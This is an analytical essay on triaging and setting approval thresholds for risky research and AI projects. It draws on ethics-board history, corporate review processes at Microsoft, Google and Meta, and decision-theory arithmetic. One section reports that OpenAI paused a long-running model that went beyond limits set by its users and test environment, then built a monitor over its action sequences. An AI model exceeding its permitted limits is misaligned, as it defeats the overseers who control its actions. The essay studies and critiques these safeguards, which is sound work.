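| Required consent missing | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| Required privacy authorisation missing | 0.56% | 0.66% | 0.85% |

The burden on low-risk research clearly fell. The figures don't give much support to Tsan's other conclusion, that the revision was largely responsible for the rise in missing consent and privacy forms. Missing consent had roughly tripled by 2018, before the new rule took effect, and hardly changed between then and 2024. Tsan had no comparison group, and the pandemic disrupted research in the middle of the period. Exempt studies don't need consent under the Common Rule, so the missing forms should have come mostly from studies that boards were still reviewing.

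Serious harms showed no trend, which is encouraging, but there were only 13 to 39 a year, so a modest increase could have gone undetected. More worryingly, none of Tsan's five measures of protection improved. Reformers had hoped that boards freed from trivial work would protect people better in risky studies. If Tsan's measures are a fair test, that didn't happen, so a company that introduces triage should decide what its reviewers will do with the hours they save.

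These hospitals could at least find out, because each year staff audited every consent form and about a third of the studies. Tsan told Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, that most people don't conduct audits "and assume that everything is fine".

### Who should choose the level

The team that built something knows most about it and has the strongest reason to call it harmless. Federal rules don't specify who may declare a study exempt, but OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* recommend that researchers not make that decision alone, because of the conflict of interest. Having reviewers decide removes the conflict but takes some of the time that triage is supposed to save.

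An obvious compromise is to screen studies with an automated tool. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US agencies and research institutions, tested one between 2014 and 2017 on 542 cases from ten universities. Researchers answered a series of questions, which took less than 15 minutes on average, and each university's board judged the same studies independently. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, the tool fully processed 264 cases, and its decisions matched the board's in 81% of them. It flagged about 30% of all cases for a closer look, for example because they involved children or prisoners. It flagged another 120 because the researchers seemed not to understand the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

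The article suggests that agreement might have reached 94% without ten or more cases in which a university was stricter than the rules required, and up to 23 in which a researcher misunderstood a category. It's fair to exclude the cases of university strictness, but the misunderstandings should count, because people will misunderstand the questions in real use too. Excluding only the strictness cases puts agreement at about 85%. That figure still only measures agreement with boards, which, as Larson found, don't agree with one another. Researchers in the pilot also had little to gain from slanting their answers, since a board would look at the study whatever they said.

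The tool's worst fault was failing to screen properly for sensitive subjects, such as drug use or crime, in studies that could identify people. Its designers added questions about these subjects and put all the questions that would disqualify a study at the beginning. In a demonstration, a researcher with an ineligible study found out in under four minutes. The screening failure is a good reason to test a questionnaire on old cases before relying on it.

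For AI work, it is probably best for the team to supply facts, a tool to assign the level, and a reviewer to have the power to change it. The team should be asked questions whose answers the reviewer can check later, such as "Can the agent send email without a person's approval?" An optimistic engineer could answer no in good faith to "Is this project high-risk?", because the answer is a matter of opinion.

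### What triggers review at Microsoft and Google

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees answer a small set of factual questions about a generative AI product, and software routes them to the requirements that apply. The company has added quality controls to check the results. It received nearly 2,500 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026.

Some projects also go to a central Sensitive Uses team. The trigger is that foreseeable use or misuse could do one of the following:

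- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets health care first would;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras that watch public spaces might.

According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its submission to an international reporting scheme, teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of certain projects and take additional steps. Microsoft also keeps a list of restricted uses. When it deploys other firms' AI applications, it prohibits these uses outright, so nobody has to review them.

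The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Copilot Cowork qualified for review because it is an agent that can send email and schedule meetings, and Copilot Health because it answers medical questions, a sensitive subject.

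These triggers describe effects on people, so they can still apply when the technology changes, and Microsoft didn't need a new one when agents arrived. But a team can only report effects it foresees, and a new capability may have effects nobody has thought of. In 2025 the company started an Emerging Technologies program to advise teams on capabilities that its formal policy may not yet cover, such as AI systems that remember their users. The published numbers show how much work enters the process but not how often review changes anything, so readers can't tell from them whether the triggers are too wide or too narrow.

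Google requires some reviews and offers others on request. Model releases need approval from Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, and applications built on the models go through their own launch reviews, according to Google (2026). Google says any team can also ask for advice on applying its AI Principles, the company's ethical commitments. Reviewers look through new research papers and product ideas themselves, and a council of senior executives decides cases that affect several products.

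Google's Responsible Innovation team handled much of this work before the company reorganised it in early 2024. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the team reviewed more than 500 projects in a year, including the Bard chatbot, although most teams did not have to consult it. Voluntary review probably causes less resentment, and plenty of engineers seem to have wanted the help, given how many projects were reviewed. But the teams most likely to ask for review are those already worried about a problem, so it works better as an addition to compulsory triggers than as the only check on a careless team before launch.

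### Approving a category once, and reopening a case

Reviewers can save more time by approving a whole category of work in advance. Ethics boards have done this for researchers who need to reach a disaster quickly (*Getting Interdisciplinary Teams into the Field*). Google's cloud business similarly reviewed its standard products in depth, so it could focus its reviews of customer deals on custom uses (Frey, 2020, *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*).

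*At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* (Kahn, 2022) reports that both of Google Cloud's committees turned work away. The committee for general products was wary of software to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment, because a government could adapt it to track dissidents. The committee for custom projects declined a system to judge callers' stress from their breathing and voice. Andrew Moore, who led the company's cloud AI work, told Kahn that he got angry when people claimed an automatic system could check for such problems. Frey, who had tried to write a decision tree that sorts uses into fine and not fine, also warned against using one.

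They were right about the final decision, because no short form could have revealed the dissidents. But a form can still send a camera system to people who might notice them.

Pre-approved categories and individual approvals both need limits, because the thing approved will change. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives ethics boards a fast track for minor changes, so they don't have to start again whenever a researcher rewords a question. The 2018 revision dropped much of the yearly re-review, which shifted the emphasis from scheduled reviews to reviews prompted by changes. That suits AI, because models don't change on a yearly schedule. The approval should list what reopens the case, such as further training, a new tool, a new kind of user or the loss of a safeguard. Exempt studies are a weak point, because researchers can change them without approval, and a study can stop qualifying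 for its exemption without anyone noticing.

### Meta's automated risk review

Meta has gone much further than using software to choose a level of review. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, people reviewed almost every new feature of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as loss of privacy, harm to children and the spread of falsehoods, and had to approve updates before they went out to billions of users. Privacy reviews have been compulsory since 2012, when Meta reached an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission over its handling of personal information, according to current and former employees.

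Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision identifies areas of risk and sets requirements, and the team itself verifies before launch that it has met them. A person may review a project if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but this no longer happens by default, and the team decides when it is needed. Unlike the ethics boards' tool, which only decided whether a study could skip review, Meta's also sets the requirements a project must meet.

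Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle novel and complex issues. It also said it audited the automated decisions on projects no human had assessed. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the aim was to simplify decision-making. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated effort as long as people oversaw it.

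The internal documents also showed that Meta was considering automated review for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These don't sound like low-risk subjects. Meta's defence could still be true, since any subject includes some low-risk changes, but it would then depend heavily on how well the questionnaire distinguishes them from high-risk ones.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, agreed the company could streamline its reviews but thought pushing automation too far would make them worse. Most engineers and product managers aren't privacy experts, he said, and Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. Some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks. A former executive said more launches with less scrutiny meant higher risks. Another former employee called the automation plan almost self-defeating,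 because outsiders regularly found problems in new products that Meta should have taken more seriously. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, argued that assessing risk requires several kinds of expertise and knowing who will use a product. EU users may keep more of the old protection, since Meta left decisions about them with its headquarters in Ireland.

Meta's own account, published in March 2026, sounds more cautious. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that AI fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals and code for problems. In most cases AI does a first pass and experts check for accuracy. But the goal is still to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default", and it isn't clear whether the experts check every decision or only some.

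Protti wrote that the program made reviews faster and more accurate, but gave no error rates or audit results. Those figures matter because there are tens of thousands of reviews a year. If there were 30,000, and the system decided 90% of them and wrongly cleared one in 200 of those, it would let through 135 risky launches a year. The true number might be ten times smaller or larger, and only the audits could show what it is.

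Meta has a different tool that scores the risk of code changes. Meta says the tool let engineers make more than 10,000 changes with minimal disruption during a partner event in 2024, when the company would normally have frozen its code. Engineers usually notice quickly when a change breaks a website, so they can correct the tool's mistakes, but a feature that exposes teenagers to strangers may do harm for months before anyone connects the harm with a review form.

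### Sorting six submissions

An AI company could begin with a rule short enough for engineers to remember. This one is invented:

1. Work in a pre-approved category needs only a notice to the reviewers.
2. Other work gets full review if it trains a model on material about dangerous biology, chemistry or cyberattack, lets a model take actions that nobody approves and nobody can undo, or removes a safeguard on which an earlier approval relied.
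3. If none of that applies, it gets light review when it gives a model a new tool, new personal data or a new group of users.
4. Everything else goes ahead with an entry in a log.

"Don't know" counts as yes. Here is how the rule sorts six submissions:

| Submission | What decides it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a chatbot's instructions to make its answers shorter | Nothing applies | Log entry |
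| Fine-tune a model on virology papers for a vaccine laboratory | Dangerous biology | Full |
| Build an internal agent that reads staff calendars and drafts replies for people to send | New tool, personal data | Light |
| Let the same agent send the replies itself | Actions nobody approves or can undo | Full |
| Offer an existing homework helper to children under 13 | New group of users | Light |
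| Switch off a model's refusals in a sealed test environment to see what it will do | Pre-approved category | Notice |

Some of these review levels are debatable. Light review looks too light for the children's product, so whoever handles it must be able to escalate it. Full review may be excessive for an agent that only confirms meetings, and once reviewers have approved a few such agents, they should write a category for them. The sealed test would have needed full review if nobody had pre-approved such experiments, and researchers might then have avoided a useful experiment.

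A team in a hurry could get around the rule without telling an outright lie. The virology team could describe its data as "scientific literature". The chatbot team could shorten the instructions by deleting the line that tells the model not to recommend drug doses. The agent's developers could add a button that sends a reply, then a setting that remembers the user's choice, and then turn that setting on for everyone, so that each step looks trivial. To prevent this, the rule should require teams to compare each new version with the one reviewers last approved, rather than the previous one.

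Random checks would catch some of the rest. Suppose reviewers pick 5% of the log entries at random and compare each with what the team actually changed. If a team mislabels one change, the reviewers have a 5% chance of finding it. If it mislabels 20, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one. The checks are therefore much better at detecting repeated mislabeling than a single case, but a single mislabeled change could be dangerous. To catch a single case, reviewers need the company's computing logs, which would show that a model had been trained on virology.

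Even if reviewers check 100 entries and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 60 mis-sorted changes in a log of 2,000. When they do find a mis-sorted change, they should ask how it happened before they blame anyone. If several teams have misread the same question, as 120 cases in the universities' pilot suggest people will, the reviewers should rewrite it. If one team keeps misreading a question to its own advantage, the reviewers can stop letting that team classify its own work.

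## Setting the standard for approving, limiting or blocking

Once sorting has sent risky work to reviewers, they have to decide how much risk is too much. Company rules often set the limit with a word such as "acceptable", which two sensible people can interpret very differently. Decision theory provides a more exact starting point.

Suppose a project will either turn out to be safe or cause a harm that costs H, and reviewers put the probability of harm at p. If they approve it, the expected cost is p × H. If they block it, nobody suffers the harm, but there is a probability of 1 − p that they have stopped safe work, at a cost of D. The expected cost of blocking is therefore (1 − p) × D. Blocking is the better choice when

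p × H > (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to p > D / (D + H).

If the loss from approving a harmful project (H) is 100 and the loss from blocking a safe one (D) is 1, the threshold for blocking is a 1/101 chance of harm, or about 1%. Both losses can be in dollars or lives, as long as the unit is the same. At a 3% chance of harm, the expected loss is 3 from approving the project and about 0.97 from blocking it, so the reviewers should block it even though it would probably have been safe. At a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is 0.1 from approving it and about 1 from blocking it, so they should approve it.

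If a team can fix the problem and resubmit, D is only the cost of the delay, but it is easy to mistake it for the value of the whole project. Suppose a new agent would earn $2 million a month and a serious failure would cost $300 million. A three-month block would cost $6 million if the agent was safe, which gives a threshold of about 2%. A permanent block might cost $60 million, which raises the threshold to about 17%. Reviewers can therefore justify a temporary block at a much lower risk than a permanent one, provided they specify what would end it.

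Statisticians use the same ratio to decide when to stop a clinical trial early. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) calls the simple version naive because it doesn't account for the cost of enrolling patients or for evidence arriving in stages. The formula for AI projects has similar gaps, since it omits the cost of the review and allows only two choices.

### How blame moves the threshold

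The formula is meant to count costs to everyone, but reviewers also weigh the consequences for themselves, and they are blamed far more for missing a hazard than for a false block. Suppose a reviewer treats H as ten times its true size and D as a tenth of its true size. The threshold falls from 1/101, or about 1%, to 0.1/1,000.1, or about 0.01%, which is about a hundred times stricter. This reviewer will block a project with a 0.1% chance of harm, even though the expected cost of blocking it is about ten times that of approving it.

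An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch may make the opposite mistake. If the engineer estimates H at a tenth of its true size and D at ten times its true size, the threshold becomes 50%. The engineer and the reviewer could then agree that a project has a 2% chance of causing harm and still find each other's conclusions absurd. Discussing H and D would help them more than going over the test results again.

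Executives can reduce this burden on reviewers by setting H and D in advance for each broad class of work, so that reviewers have to estimate only p. When an approved project causes harm, managers should ask whether the estimate was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Among projects that each have a 0.5% chance of causing harm, about one in 200 will cause it, however good the reviewers are.

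### The suspensions of 1998 to 2002

American ethics boards learned to fear approving a harmful study much more than blocking a good one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts eight major hospitals and universities where the federal government suspended or restricted research between 1998 and 2002. The National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) puts the number of academic institutions under such sanctions at nearly a dozen.

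The regulators had themselves come under attack. *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, a blog post that clarifies the dates, describes two waves of enforcement. In June 1998, a government inspector general criticised the oversight system, and the office in charge of it became much more aggressive over the next two years. A new office replaced that one in 2000 and shut down research at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, after a volunteer died. In the first wave, at least, the inspector general blamed the regulator, which then blamed the universities and their boards.

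Some of the faults were procedural. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) reports that federal officials visited the university's medical centre in December 1998 and found board meetings without a quorum, patchy records and varying numbers of members voting. They also objected that two officials who handled grants and contracts had a conflict of interest. After five months of discussion, the government suspended clinical research, which resumed within four days. In a memorandum published by Duke Health, the centre's leaders, who had an obvious interest in saying so, told staff that the federal officials had found "no indication or evidence that any study participant was put at risk". Amber's *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* reports that regulators halted all research on human subjects at Virginia Commonwealth University after a father complained about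 questions on family history that his daughter was asked in a genetics study.

The healthy volunteer in the Johns Hopkins case had inhaled hexamethonium in a study of how the airways relax. In its letter to the university, OHRP (2001) found that neither the researchers nor the board had obtained published work linking the chemical to lung damage, which a routine search would have turned up. The supplier's label said the chemical was for laboratory use only. Board members did not discuss most new studies at a meeting, and the medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. The boards were rubber-stamping studies, although the inspectors described their members as sincerely committed to protecting participants. OHRP thought the boards were overburdened and that the university needed more boards and staff. The suspension put $300 million of federal funding on hold, according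 to PBS's *Research Halt*.

The claim that the government punished universities over paperwork is only partly true. *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters* (Weil, Rooney and colleagues, 2010) counted the problems cited in the regulator's letters. Between October 1998 and June 2002, the regulator criticised 55% of the institutions it wrote to for the way they first reviewed studies, 55% for their written procedures, and 51% for consent forms or the consent process. In the following five years, poor records accounted for only 4% of its findings. However, half of the paper's authors worked for the regulator, and a finding about "review" could itself concern a procedure.

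In *Regulating Human Research*, the sociologist Sarah Babb explains why procedure mattered so much. Federal auditors could not set ethical precedents, so they mainly checked whether a board had followed the required steps and could prove it. Universities didn't know exactly what would satisfy the auditors, so they adopted the most conservative reading of the rules and hired professionals to apply it. By 2007, more than half the offices in one survey had at least three full-time staff, whereas a board had once had only a volunteer chair and a clerk. Babb calls this period an "era of hypercompliance". The strictness began to ease in the mid-2000s, when the burden on medical research became too great for the universities themselves.

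A missing signature could now cost a university hundreds of millions of dollars, while a study that started four months late cost it very little. But H in the formula is then the university's loss from failing an audit, which has little to do with the harm a bad experiment does to a patient. The boards became stricter about things an auditor could see, which may be why researchers complain so much about the wording of consent forms. An AI company that judges its reviewers by whether their paperwork is complete can expect the same kind of caution. Its reviewers will demand more documents, and a dangerous model with complete documents may still get through.

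### Limited release

Reviewers often have a third choice, which is to let the work go ahead on a small scale or with extra safeguards. A company might offer a model only to its own staff, or to a few hundred customers whose use it monitors. Suppose this costs 0.2 whatever happens, in lost use and extra work, and reduces the harm from 100 to 10 if things go wrong. The expected cost is 0.2 + 10p. Here are the three choices at four levels of risk:

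| Probability of harm | Full release | Limited release | Block | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.00 | Full release |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | Limited release |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Limited release |
| 10% | 10.00 | 1.20 | 0.90 | Block |

Limited release is better than full release when 0.2 + 10p is less than 100p, so when p is above about 0.2%. It is better than blocking when 0.2 + 10p is less than 1 − p, so when p is below about 7%. If reviewers could only approve or block, they should block everything above 1%. Adding limited release lets them allow work with a risk of up to about 7% to continue in restricted form, but they should also restrict work between about 0.2% and 1% that they would otherwise have approved outright.

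The upper end of the middle range is also more than 30 times its lower end, so reviewers can make quite a large error in estimating p and still choose correctly. A reviewer who isn't sure whether the risk is 0.5% or 2% would choose limiting in either case, but wouldn't know which to choose if the only options were approving and blocking.

All this depends on the safeguards working. If they reduce the harm only to 50, limited release is best only between 0.4% and about 1.6%. A reviewer who approves a release because of a safeguard therefore needs evidence about the safeguard as well as the model. Fear of blame also narrows the range. The anxious reviewer described earlier, who counts harms at ten times their size and the downsides of caution at a tenth, would switch from limited release to a block at a risk of about 0.08%.

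### How OpenAI paused a model and restored it

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes something like this sequence with a model that the company had built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given some of its staff access and was monitoring their use. The model sometimes pursued its task by going beyond the limits that its users and test environment had set. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour, so the company paused access.

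OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep its instructions in mind over long tasks. It also built a monitor that looks at the model's whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and staff judged all of the missed misbehaviour to be of low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

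OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative, and has since adjusted them to cut unnecessary interruptions. A low threshold makes sense right after an incident, when p is uncertain and probably higher than anyone had thought. As evidence builds up, the same threshold becomes over-cautious and someone has to raise it, but ethics boards rarely had anyone whose job was to do that.

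Outsiders can check little of this account. OpenAI gave no figures for how many bad actions the monitor caught, how often it interrupted harmless work or how far the adjustments reduced those interruptions. It built some of the tests from the same incidents it then replayed, which makes the tests easier to pass, and it noted that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. Letting users dismiss a false alarm keeps D low, but a user who sees many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

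### Does delay kill?

D can include lives. Critics of ethics boards argue that slow review kills patients by keeping good treatments from them. Their best-known example is ISIS-2, a trial of anti-clotting drugs for heart attacks, published in 1988. It recruited patients much faster in Britain than in the United States, where doctors had to obtain fully informed consent. Two critics, Whitney and Schneider, estimated how many people died because the trial finished late, and Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their sum:

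19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives.

(Those rounded figures actually give nearer 6,600.) By the same method, the average 77 days an application spent in review in New South Wales in 2012 would lead to 2,087 deaths in a trial like this one. But the researchers had the application for 32 of those days, presumably to make changes.

Hunter first replies that at least some of the ISIS-2 delay, and perhaps most of it, came from the duty to get informed consent. Doctors ought to get consent whether or not a board makes them, so review isn't to blame for the whole delay. Hunter sees a bigger flaw in judging review by its effect on a single study, especially one as unusually successful as ISIS-2. Many trials find that a treatment doesn't work, and no one dies because those trials are delayed. If one trial in 20 did as much good as ISIS-2 and the rest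 did none, an eight-month delay would lead to about 330 deaths per trial on average, which is still a lot.

Hunter puts more weight on another, less convincing argument, that waiting for approval hardly changes the total amount of research because researchers work on something else in the meantime. That may be true, but if every trial starts 77 days late, every successful treatment still reaches patients 77 days late.

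The US Food and Drug Administration usually wants a trial designed so that a useless drug would have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing. (This is different from p, the chance that a particular project is harmful.) *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used data on the burden of different diseases to find the limit that would do patients the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual limit was too lax. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a drug that fails and a great deal if the regulator rejects one that works.

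*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of that work, calls it "uninformed and vacuous" to accuse a regulator of being too strict or too lax without specifying the burden of the disease. The same criticism applies to engineers who call a safety team over-cautious without giving a value for H. The paper also shows that the method can be used in reverse, to work out from an existing threshold how its users must be weighing the two errors. If an AI company's reviewers block anything with more than a 0.01% chance of harm, they are treating a missed hazard as about 10,000 times as bad as a false block, and the company can ask them whether they intended that ratio.

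Loosening a standard also changes what people submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) considers a drug company that suspects its product is useless. The company will still pay for a trial if its chance of passing by luck, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the cost of the trial. If the trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the break-even chance is 5%. Above that, useless drugs could make up nearly all of those that pass. To keep them below a quarter, the paper recommends limiting the chance of passing by luck to about a quarter of the break-even point, or 1.25% in this example. AI teams might respond similarly. If reviewers relax because past submissions were safe, teams may submit riskier work, and the old estimate of p will then be too low.

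### The 2026 exchange over ethics boards

In May 2026, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026) revived the argument that ethics approval causes large numbers of avoidable deaths. Joshua Pearce, of Western University in Ontario, argues that boards protect patients whom an experiment might visibly injure but forget those who die waiting for treatment. He wants people with terminal illnesses to decide for themselves how much risk to accept in a trial, while the board makes sure they have good information. He cites the Covid vaccines, which arrived about ten months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, as proof that the usual, slower timetable is a choice.

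Pearce writes that for every life saved by keeping bad drugs off the market, thousands are lost, but he shows no calculation for that ratio. Much of his evidence also concerns drug regulation, which an ethics board does not control. It includes a 1973 study of the law that made companies prove their drugs work, and long gaps between American approval of a drug and its approval in China or Japan.

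Robert Steel and Min-Fu Tsan wrote replies, and *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (Pearce, 2026) answered both in July. According to Pearce, Steel shared his frustration but doubted that giving patients more control was the right solution, and feared that new patient councils would add bureaucracy. Pearce thought Steel's strongest points were about the effects on other people. If patients get experimental drugs outside a trial, for example, it takes longer to learn whether the drugs work, and someone has to pay for them.

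Tsan was much less sympathetic. According to Pearce, he objected that no data showed that board review delays trials, and that the 2018 revision of the Common Rule had dealt with the problem of several boards reviewing one study. Tsan also warned against mistaking research for treatment, since a patient who joins a trial may end up in the group that doesn't get the new drug.

Pearce has the stronger case on whether boards cause delay. He cites a project that cut a board's review time from 63 days to 18.8, which shows that the board had been causing some delay. His longest figure, a median of 784 days from the first submission to a regulator to the opening of a site in a stroke trial, is less persuasive because that period includes much besides ethics review. Clinical Leader (2026) reports that board approval and contract negotiations together can add up to 13 months to an American trial,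 and that getting a hospital ready routinely takes more than 160 days. Pearce accepts that boards are only one of several causes of delay. Nobody in the exchange produced a sound estimate of how many people die because of ethics review alone.

An AI company will hear similar claims about medical products, and reviewers should neither dismiss them nor accept them in full. Suppose a team claims that its diagnostic tool will prevent 100 deaths a month and that review has delayed it by two months. By the team's account, review has led to 200 deaths. If the tool has a one-in-four chance of working as well as the team hopes, and half the delay came from a contract with a hospital, the expected number of deaths due to review is 25. That is far fewer than 200 but still enough to outweigh many small risks.

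### Where the formula strains

When a possible harm is very large, the threshold for blocking a project falls below what people can measure. If H is a million times D, reviewers should block any project with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing the harm. Testers would need about three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was that low. Even then, the tests would have to resemble real use, and OpenAI's evaluations missed the behaviour that led it to pause its long-running model. For harms this large, setting rules about capabilities and safeguards, as OpenAI's framework does, is more practical than asking reviewers for a probability.

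A huge H can also justify blocking any project, because someone can always imagine a route from a new chatbot feature to a catastrophe, and nobody can prove that its probability is below one in a million. Reviewers should therefore ask for a specific account of how this project could cause the harm, including which capabilities the model would need and who would have to misuse it. If no one can give such an account, the catastrophe shouldn't count against the project.

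The formula also applies to only one project at a time. Suppose a company approves 100 projects in a year, each with a 0.9% chance of a harm that costs 100. Each project falls just under the threshold, but the chance that at least one will cause the harm is about 60%. A company that could absorb the loss might accept that. If one such harm would ruin the company or kill thousands of people, the company needs a limit on the total risk for the year as well as a threshold for each project.

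The case for waiting is stronger when a harm is irreversible, because the company can lift a block next month but can't take back a model whose weights it has published. Suppose a month's delay causes a loss of 0.1 and gives the company time to run a test that will show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting is then better than immediate release at any risk above 0.1%. Delay helps only if it produces new evidence, though. If no one runs the test, the reviewers will be just as uncertain a month later and will have the same reason to ask for another delay.

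Reviewers often disagree about p. If they think all the estimates are equally credible, they should use the average, which the highest estimate can dominate. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 10%. The average is just over 1%, so on the two-choice rule the tenth expert's estimate is enough to block the project. Blocking might be right if that expert has noticed something the others missed, but it would be absurd if they say 10% about every project, so the reviewers should find out which is true before averaging. In the meantime, limited release is again the best choice on these numbers, and it may also produce evidence that helps resolve the disagreement.

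The hardest harms to count are those to people outside the review. In Healthy Debate's *How do patients feel about research ethics review?* (2025), members of a patients' group in Ontario complain that patients' voices have been missing from Canada's debate over reforming the boards. Pearce would let patients choose, which makes sense when the risk is to their own bodies, though even then researchers accept limits. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* cites John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. A dangerous AI model threatens others, so its users can't accept the risk for everyone.

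Ignoring outsiders' losses can move the threshold far in either direction. Suppose a harm would cause 100 units of loss, 10 of them to the company, and blocking safe work would lose the company 1 unit. If reviewers count only the company's losses, they will approve anything with less than a 9% chance of harm. If they also count the losses of everyone else the model might hurt, the threshold drops to 1%. But blocking safe work also hurts the outsiders the model would have helped, and if their losses raise the total loss from a false block to 5 units, the right threshold is just under 5%.

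## Keeping review times short and predictable

Slow review delays safe projects even when reviewers approve them, and the American scientists in Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's survey rated prompt review as what they most wanted from an ethics board. Yet nobody knows how much delay these boards cause overall. Silberman and Kahn (2011) looked for every study with original data on the costs of IRB review and found 52. They counted a cost as a burden only if it added nothing to the protection of participants. In some studies, waiting for approval had delayed the start of a project, and boards that received identical protocols sometimes asked for different changes. Silberman and Kahn concluded that boards do impose a burden, but that the evidence was too limited to estimate its size or to base reforms on. The exception was research at several institutions, where they concluded that review by each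 local board was likely to be burdensome.

Campaigners for reform have been less careful. The Institute for Progress cites the same review in concluding that boards impose "substantial and uneven burdens", although Silberman and Kahn said that nobody could validly estimate the size of the burden.

Review times vary widely among the boards that publish them. Boston University Medical Campus' *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives a median of 22 days for new studies that went to the full board and reached a decision in the third quarter of 2026, and five days for expedited ones. According to the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 4 (Q4) Dashboard*, the medians there in late 2024 were 61 days for full-board review and 63 for expedited review, so expedited review was no faster. Researchers also can't plan around a median, because individual studies vary too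 much. The Boston figure for full-board review covers only nine studies, which took from one to 109 days.

### What slowed 807 trials in California

*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) provides the most useful evidence on what causes the waits. It covered 807 trials of drugs and medical devices that boards at five University of California campuses had received and approved during 2014. It measured how long staff took to prepare each application for a committee, and how long the committee then took to approve it.

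The total wait was most strongly linked to the number of side reviews, which are checks by other offices. Examples include reviews by a biosafety committee and "coverage analyses", which determine which of a trial's costs Medicare or another insurer will pay. Trials that needed a biosafety review took a median of 81 days, and those that needed a coverage analysis took 73. At three campuses, only 15% of trials had three or more side reviews and the median wait was 58 days, compared with half of trials and 85 days at the other two. All five campuses follow the same university policies, so Caligiuri and colleagues suspect that people were interpreting them differently. They recommend adding worked examples to a policy to show when a board can settle a question without sending it to another office.

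A few committees also caused a large share of the delay. Among late-stage trials at several hospitals, three of the 15 committees handled 30% of the studies but produced 82% of the unusually long committee reviews. Their median review time was 57 days, compared with 28.5 days for the other 12. Caligiuri and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possible causes, including heavy workloads, members who ask for extra information because they don't know the field, and members who compete to find errors.

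Staff with more applications each took longer to prepare them, while offices with more certified professionals were faster. Accreditation made no difference.

The median wait fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 by the third, while the boards' directors received monthly reports. Caligiuri and colleagues credit the frequent feedback, but they had no comparison group, and the reports covered the number of applications and mistakes in the data. The team also counted only trials that a board approved by 31 December, which would have produced some of the fall by itself. A trial that arrived in early January could take 11 months and still count, but one that arrived on 30 September needed approval within 92 days, so the slowest trials dropped out of the later figures.

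A follow-up at the San Diego campus, *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* (Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues, 2018), gives better evidence that feedback helps. One committee there was slower than the rest with company-sponsored trials, and was found to be repeating a scientific review that the Food and Drug Administration had already done, on protocols that the university had no power to change. The campus gave the chairs of the slowest committees training and figures on their performance, and the committee's median review time then matched the others'. A slow committee might have sped up anyway, but in this case someone had identified the unnecessary work that was taking up its time.

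### Delay before the application arrives

A board's own figures leave out the time before it receives an application. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one study through approval at 14 hospitals. The hospitals took an average of 45 business days to submit the study for review, and the boards took 14 to approve it. Another 30 passed before the study began, so the boards accounted for about a sixth of the total. The study, in which nurses recorded the everyday failures they had to work around, carried little risk, and the coordinating centre had supplied templates that already answered the questions on the form. Two hospitals were slow to submit because of other demands, such as accreditation visits, but the rest still averaged 33 days.

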